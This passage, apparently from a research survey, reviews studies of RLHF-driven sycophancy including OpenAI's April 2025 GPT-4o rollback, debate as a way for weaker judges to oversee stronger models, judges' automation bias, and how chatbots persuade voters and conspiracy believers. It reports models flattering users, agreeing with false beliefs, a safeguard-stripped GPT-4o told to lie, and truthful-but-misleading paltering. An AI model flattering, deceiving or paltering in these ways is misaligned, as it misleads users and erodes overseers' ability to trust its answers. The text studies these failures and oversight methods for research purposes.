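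For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting one. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 2. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would agree just under 3% of the time with β = 1. A model that is already very unlikely to agree with the user is therefore fairly safe from this effect. When training is strong, however, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections earn more on average.

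The reward gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. In standard reward models, it depends on how decisively each answer wins as well as on which type wins more often. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine mediocre corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, excellent correction to the agreeing answer 99% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of all comparisons, yet the average correction gets a slightly higher reward.

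Shapira and colleagues tested how common the gap is in practice by adding a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers per prompt grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

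Human feedback, as these reward models represent it, favours correcting a false belief on most prompts that contain one, so it is hard to describe RLHF as simply good or bad for honesty. The theory assumes unlimited ratings and exact training, but the experiment supports its main prediction, that the reward gap shows which way the model will move.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop such agreement from becoming more common, which is one point in the example above. This requires a program that can recognise such agreement during training, and a model might learn to exploit the program's mistakes. Other researchers have reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty, but Shapira and colleagues did not test whether their version preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

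They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the user who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone with a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it, while an independent rater may not hold that belief. Chatbot companies collect a lot of feedback from these users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used this kind of feedback in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about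 a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the ratings.

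The case is clearer evidence about checking models. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results suggested that they liked it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to produce. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would in future block a launch over doubts like the testers', even when user trials looked good.

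A developer can also rely less on human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes replacing raters with a language model, which is much cheaper and seems to work about as well for tasks such as summarising. But this method has many of the same problems as human ratings, and many systems keep some human supervision. The survey also describes rewarding answers that pass an external check, such as a proof checker or a set of tests. Forecasts can be checked against what happened. External checks don't help much if they are as easy to pass as the one in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

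## Two models arguing opposite answers before a judge

A rater who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when somebody points it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second model to do this. Both models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. In the original proposal the models choose what to argue and may agree, but in most experiments researchers assign one model the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can count how often the judge picks correctly.

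The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model that learns to win debates should learn to be honest, because its opponent will expose its lies. In Willis's second chess exercise, an opponent trying to win would have pointed out the pawn capture that the reader never asked about, though the reader might still not have understood why it worked.

### Narrowing a dispute to one point

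Debates can be short because the models only have to argue about the step they disagree on. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a model claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, one more than the true number. The judge cannot count them, but the opponent can demand separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent says which. The model then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds, the dispute is about whether one number is prime. The judge can easily check this, and will have done 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests.

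The opponent has to know which half is wrong, and everyone has to accept that the halves add up to the whole. Everyday questions divide less neatly. In another example, one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge can check how long the service takes, but this matters only if Bali is otherwise the better choice.

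Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters were perfect. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a third program, saw only six pixels of the image. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them.

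### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. Most used QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used to study RLHF. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to search a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw short extracts that the writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw both the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further.

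The writers had not replied to each other, which might have explained the result. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges got 74.8% of questions right with the story and extracts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

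Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judges, who saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had certified as genuine. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debating team. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who defends the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise, much like the persuaders in the quiz experiments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with models as debaters, and added judges who had no help. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

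| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | One adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84 | 74 | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78 | 80 | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | A model | 76 | 54 | 48 |

The ten-point lead for debates between people is only just statistically significant. The single-adviser sessions also began months after the debates, with a partly different group of participants. When GPT-4 took the place of people, judges were no more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, probably because GPT-4 was bad at both roles. It kept repeating the same quotations, and as a single adviser it lied so poorly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%).

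Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers, who had no opponent, became more persuasive. This matters for RLHF, where training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

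*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges also become more accurate when models are trained to win debates. Accuracy rose even in one-turn debates, where neither side could reply. In these one-turn tests, judges also became more accurate as single advisers grew more skilled, unlike in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Judges read two opposing arguments side by side whether the models had trained as debaters or as single advisers, but they were more accurate with the debaters. Part of the benefit may therefore come from what a model learns to write when it trains against an opponent.

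Two things limit these results. The judges could trust the quotations because they had been checked, and Khan and colleagues expect that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Also, a model that could read the whole story answered 92.5% of questions correctly. Somebody who trusted that model would have done better by asking it directly than by judging a debate, so debate is useful only if the model might not report what it knows.

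### When the judge has the same information

In the story experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read a text the judge had not. A future model might also reason better than its judge, and quotations would not make up for that difference. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of advantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using models as judges on nine sets of questions. On three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

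Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat, because its single adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time. When the questions were about an article the judge could not see, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone, but not better than letting it read the article. On the other questions, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

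The researchers then let the models choose which answer to defend, as in ordinary use. Judges believed a single adviser about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debates they rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected a few more right ones. That trade-off is probably good for a developer who plans to train a model on the judge's verdicts, because a model learns to mislead when the judge accepts its wrong answers.

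### Judges who start with a belief

People judging a story they have not read have almost no opinion about the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who already had an opinion. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific developments such as quantum computers and images of black holes. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement paired with it was that the government funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable.

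Five versions of the experiment involved 507 people in total. Each person first said which of two general claims they believed, for instance that someone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one has. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Nobody was allowed to look anything up, and there was no tool for checking the debaters' claims.

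Among the 92 people who read a debate about their pair of statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. More people had started out wrong than right, so random switching would also have raised accuracy somewhat, with 13 or 14 of the 23 who switched ending up right. Among the 80 people who had a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

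The improvement is probably real, but it is easy to overrate. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be chance. The debate group's final score is also not clearly better than random guessing. People who had started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong. Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy, since those who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories.

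Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6% on the earlier question. Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions, but an increase of this size could also be due to chance.

The model judges went through the same steps. Their training had already covered most of the facts, so in a second version the researchers instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the debate, with a dagger marking statistically significant changes.

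| Judge | With its own beliefs | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 → 57.6 † | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 † | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 † |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 † |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 → 47.5 † | – |

The paper's title slightly overstates these results, since some models did improve. But Gemma 3 4B got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve in either version. When Claude was assigned a belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% if the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% if the belief was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, apparently because Claude tended to defer to the adviser.

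### Why people gained more than models

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The human judges knew little about the topics, so the debaters could tell them a lot. Most of the model judges already knew the facts and had little room to improve. The model judges with false beliefs were wrong because of an instruction, not because they lacked information. This explanation fits the results of Khan and colleagues, whose model judge could not have known the stories' answers and improved from 48% to 76%.

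It does not explain why some models got worse. Carro and colleagues think the gap in ability between debater and judge may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too similar to the debaters to learn from them, and Gemma, a very small model, may be too weak to evaluate their arguments. The researchers did not vary this gap on its own, so they call the explanation tentative. Models may also have had little practice at judging debates, because they are mostly trained to answer questions directly.

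People and models also had somewhat different tasks. A person with a false belief about supersonic aircraft actually held it, while a model was prompted to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that did not revise its perspective may just have been following the first instruction. For anyone who mainly wants right answers, final accuracy matters more than whether debate improved it, and debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy to 79% while raising people's to 58%. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from published sources, without involving domain experts who could have confirmed the answer key.

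### Judges who trust the model too much

Two biases could undermine any check that relies on a human judge. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that the two can combine. A judge who knows a model is usually right starts out believing its answer, then looks for evidence that supports it.

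In the test, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

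GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it, so after hours of research they were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the research made them more confident in its answer. Many reasoned that the answer was probably correct because they had found nothing against it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

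Here, the evidence raised people's confidence in wrong answers. If people weigh evidence correctly, it should on average lower that confidence, though it can be reasonable to become more confident after a search turns up no objection. The difficulty of the subjects also contributed. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

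Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on a finding from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts for questions that tested factual knowledge, Recchia and colleagues noticed that participants were right more often after shorter conversations, and most often when they had not talked to the model at all. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but participants may also have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

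This strategy can look like good judgement. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses their own answers where they know them and the model's elsewhere, they get 40% + 60% × 70% = 82% right, without catching any of the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't answer. If the model improves until it correctly answers every question the person can, the two together will be no more accurate than the model alone.

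Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare oversight methods with a model that chooses its own answer, not with one that is wrong half of the time. They knew of no published test with human judges in which any method had beaten a leading model that chose its own answers. In their preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 alone got 75% of questions right. People who chatted with it got 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%. These were single arguments without replies, so the result is only weak evidence about longer debates.

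### Making judges less biased

The simplest remedy is to keep judges from knowing which answer is the model's own. This is easy in an experiment but harder in practice, because people can often guess. Someone judging whether a model is safe, for example, can be fairly sure that its answer will be yes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that researchers deliberately show judges the model's answer first, to test whether a method still works.

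Irving and colleagues expected some bias of this kind and suggested training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, using debate only for questions that people judge well, and taking a majority vote. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before the other side could reply. Requiring one more round would easily fix this.

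Carro and colleagues tried voting by sorting their participants into groups of three after the experiment. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. If each judge is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that a majority of three is right is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

For single judges who are right 57.6% of the time, this formula gives 61%, so voting helped about as much as expected. For judges who are right 44% of the time, it gives 41%. Voting therefore makes accuracy slightly worse when most judges favour the wrong answer, as they will if they share a bias.

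Human judges became more confident after a group discussion, but their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%. Among model judges, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. It did not help panels made up of copies of one model, where judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The mixed panels also had varied personas in their prompts, so it is unclear whether the different models or the personas caused the improvement.

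### Questions without an agreed answer

In the story experiments, the right answer depended on a text that both debaters had read, so a genuine quotation could settle a point. Some questions were still ambiguous, and judges had to guess which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. A contested political or moral question has no such answer, which is partly why Carro and colleagues avoided politically divisive topics. A debate might well change people's minds on these topics, but nobody could have counted how many of the changes were improvements.

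Debaters could still narrow such a question to something checkable. A debate about whether the voting age should be 16 might come down to how many 16-year-olds vote where they are allowed to, which a judge could look up. But people who agree on turnout can still disagree about the voting age, so a debater could win the factual point without showing much about the original question. In the prime number example, settling the last step does settle the original claim, because everyone agrees on how the two are connected.

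Short debates also depend on letting a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. This works if the opponent's conclusion needs every point, but a case for a policy usually rests on many weak considerations and can still hold if one is refuted. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

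People judging political questions would also start with much firmer views. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge began 91% of debates between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that participants' beliefs would be weak, but most participants who started with a false belief still picked the wrong statement after the debate.

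## Political persuasion and the accuracy of its claims

Questions such as whether the voting age should be 16 have no answer key, so a shift in someone's opinion is not in itself a success or an error. Researchers who study political persuasion measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions and separately check the persuader's factual claims.

The largest study of this kind is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. British adults chatted online with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.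 The paper counts 76,977 participants, but this includes 42,357 different people, many of whom took part in more than one experiment.

The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

### What made models more persuasive

Model size and personal tailoring had fairly little effect on persuasion. A model trained with ten times the computing power moved opinions about 1.6 points further, and giving a model personal information about its listener added less than half a point. There was a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training by OpenAI.

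Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. For two models that anyone can download and modify, this raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6. The largest gain from persuasion training was 51%. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference to persuasion.

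The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling them to supply plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a 27% increase and the best result of the eight approaches tested. Drawing out the listener's views before arguing and appealing to the listener's moral values, two techniques that human campaigners use, both did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

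The proposed explanation is the density of factual claims. Models were generally more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across combinations of model, training and instructions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, differences between listeners are unlikely to explain the pattern. But instructions to give facts may also make messages longer or more authoritative, so this result alone does not prove that the claims made the messages more persuasive.

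### How accuracy changed

GPT-4o picked out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each one from 0 to 100. If a rating above 50 counts as accurate, 81% of the claims were accurate.

The table covers four commercial models in the last of the three experiments. The first figure in each cell is the average under the other seven instructions, and the second is the result when the model was told to focus on facts.

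| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate (%) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Asking for facts made every model more persuasive and less accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, these averages imply that inaccurate claims per conversation rose from about two to more than ten, and accurate ones from about seven to 17. A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that a model soon runs out of relevant facts it can state reliably and starts making less reliable claims.

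The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not strict. With the facts instruction, GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o were equally persuasive, but GPT-4.5 was ten points more accurate. Grok-3 made the most claims and was the least accurate, yet changed opinions less than either. In the downloadable models, persuasion training with the reward model lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, and training on successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive.

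Among models with the same later training, larger ones were more accurate. In the first experiment, accuracy ranged from 40% for a very small Qwen model to 74% for the largest Llama. Commercial models did not follow this pattern. In the second experiment, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older. However, GPT-4.5 scored 81% in the third experiment, and the August version of GPT-4o also gained nine percentage points from the second experiment to the third. Comparisons between models are therefore only reliable within one experiment.

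Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The 500 conversations that they predicted would be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

### Models against champion debaters

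If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a model has an advantage over a person because it writes much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more.

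Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

Models normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Most of the models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much they can write rather than from a better choice of arguments. Their advantage might be smaller in spoken conversation, because debaters normally speak, and here they could not paste in prepared text or type while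 waiting for a reply.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, considers it an open question why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not people. The debater study suggests that reciting facts also works for people, since human persuaders who made more claims tended to move opinions further.

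When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

### Whether false claims persuade

Models might become less accurate because falsehoods persuade, or because a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information. The model was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary instruction to use facts, and if anything slightly less. But this was a weak test because the model's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

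They also compared average opinion change across all their conditions while holding the total number of claims constant. A larger number of inaccurate claims was never associated with more persuasion. In the third experiment, their figures imply that each extra accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, and each extra inaccurate claim with almost no additional change. This may be partly because the least accurate models, such as Grok-3, were less persuasive for other reasons.

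In the debater study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The total number of claims was also a better predictor than the number of accurate claims of how persuasive each group of humans or models was. The two studies disagree about whether a false claim persuades as well as a true one, but neither gives much reason to think it persuades better. Inaccuracy seems to be mostly a by-product of making many claims, and a developer could probably make a persuasive model more accurate without making it less persuasive.

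Listeners are unlikely to force developers to do so. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Voters in three countries

A companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether a model could persuade voters about real candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

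Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, that the American conversations moved support by about two to three points on a 100-point scale. This effect is larger than that of a typical political advertisement, and about a third of it remained a month later. Support for the ballot measure moved by more than ten points, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on psychedelics than on Trump. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in an actual campaign could be quite different.

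Facts also made the models more persuasive here, but less consistently. In Canada, a conversation with a model supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 points. When the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was only 2.5 points. This instruction made no clear difference for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. The Canadian models were also about five points less accurate when told to avoid facts, the opposite of the trade-off in the larger study.

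### Accuracy on the left and right

Lin and colleagues used a model with web search, made by the company Perplexity, to score the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. In the American experiment, statements supporting Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than statements supporting Harris. The published regression implies that the gap shrank from about 35 points in the opening message to about nine in the last, mainly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate.

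The gap also appeared in other models. The researchers had 12 of them write an opening reply to 400 of the participants, and the pro-Trump replies scored almost 49 points lower. In the original conversations, too, the gap had been widest in the opening messages.

Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have more accurate information supporting some candidates than others. Models may also repeat what each candidate's supporters write online, including their mistakes. Part of the gap could come from the scoring. In one published example, the checker criticised a statement for not specifying the nature of Trump's conviction, which is an omission rather than a false claim.

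Claims for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate mainly in the United States, although Vargiu and Nai describe this as a pattern across countries. The gap was about six points in Poland and three or less in Canada when the models had their normal instructions. Arguments for and against the psychedelics measure did not detectably differ in accuracy. The American result is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model will be when it argues for right-wing policies in general.

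### Validating the automated fact-checkers

A biased checker could produce such a gap even if both sides were equally accurate. Lin and colleagues therefore compared Perplexity's ratings with those of three professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for checking. The model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average, while the professionals' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. The comparison slightly favors the model, because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. The model's average correlation with individual professionals was 0.69, still slightly above 0.62.

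Among articles the professionals agreed about, the model scored a true article higher than a false, mixed or unclear one 97% of the time. Among articles they disagreed about, this fell to 79%. Professionals often disagree about political claims.

An article is rather different from a chatbot's remark about a candidate, so Lin and colleagues also showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the checker's verdicts, to about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans. Average agreement was 4.4 out of 6, and every verdict averaged above the midpoint of 3.5, though the lowest averaged only 3.6. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because agreeing with a verdict is only a form of human approval. An average across both parties could also be above the midpoint even if most Republicans disagreed.

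Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested their own checker on 198 messages from one version of GPT-4o. The correlation between the checker's accuracy ratings and the average of two professionals' ratings was 0.84, while the correlation between the two professionals' ratings was 0.67. The researchers had chosen messages that ranged evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than with ordinary messages, most of which are fairly accurate.

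A high correlation also does not show that a checker's scores are right on average. If a checker scored every message ten points lower, the correlation would stay the same, but the share of claims scoring above 50 would fall. These checkers are therefore more reliable for comparing conditions, such as different instructions to the same model, than for showing that exactly 81% of claims are accurate.

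### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories come closer to having a right answer than most political issues do. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,724 Americans were asked to describe a theory they were unsure about, such as that the government covered up the truth about John F. Kennedy's assassination. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and the analysis included only those who started between 25 and 75.

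In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to lie. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, and the difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. This result is consistent with the quiz experiments of Jones and colleagues, where truth had almost no advantage among people who were only 50% confident.

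When the model argued against a conspiracy theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 8% when it argued for one. But people rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings might therefore prefer the version that spread conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. In the second experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

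In the third experiment, the researchers got much better results by simply telling the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. It still lowered belief in the conspiracy by 11.2 points when assigned to argue against it, but raised belief by only 4.8 points when assigned to argue for it. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of conversations. In some of these, it began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate information. Even when it did argue for the theory, the effect was about two thirds smaller than in the second experiment.

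The instruction is easy to add and seems worth using, but it works only if whoever runs the chatbot wants to be truthful, because somebody spreading a conspiracy theory can leave it out.

Correcting people afterwards also worked. In the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard arguments for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them, and had a second chatbot rebut the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its level before the first conversation. The correction came immediately after that conversation, so the result does not show how well it would work on somebody who had believed the theory for months.

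### Misleading people with true claims

Arguments for conspiracies still had some effect when the model had to be truthful. Their claims were rated almost as accurate as those in arguments against conspiracies, with averages of 90 and 91 out of 100. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A model can do this by emphasising suspicious facts and leaving out their innocent explanations.

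The same thing can happen with an ordinary policy. Suppose a chatbot is arguing that a city should lower its speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour, and makes three claims, all of them true:

- A nearby town lowered its limit to 20 in 2022.
- Serious crashes there fell from 50 in 2021 to 40 in 2023.
- Two thirds of residents in a survey said they felt safer.

Claim-level accuracy is 100%, and many listeners will conclude that the lower limit prevented about ten serious crashes a year. But suppose crashes fell by 25% over the same period in similar towns that kept the higher limit. If the nearby town had kept its limit too and followed that trend, it would have had about 37 or 38 crashes in 2023 instead of 40, so the fall from 50 to 40 is no evidence that the lower limit helped.

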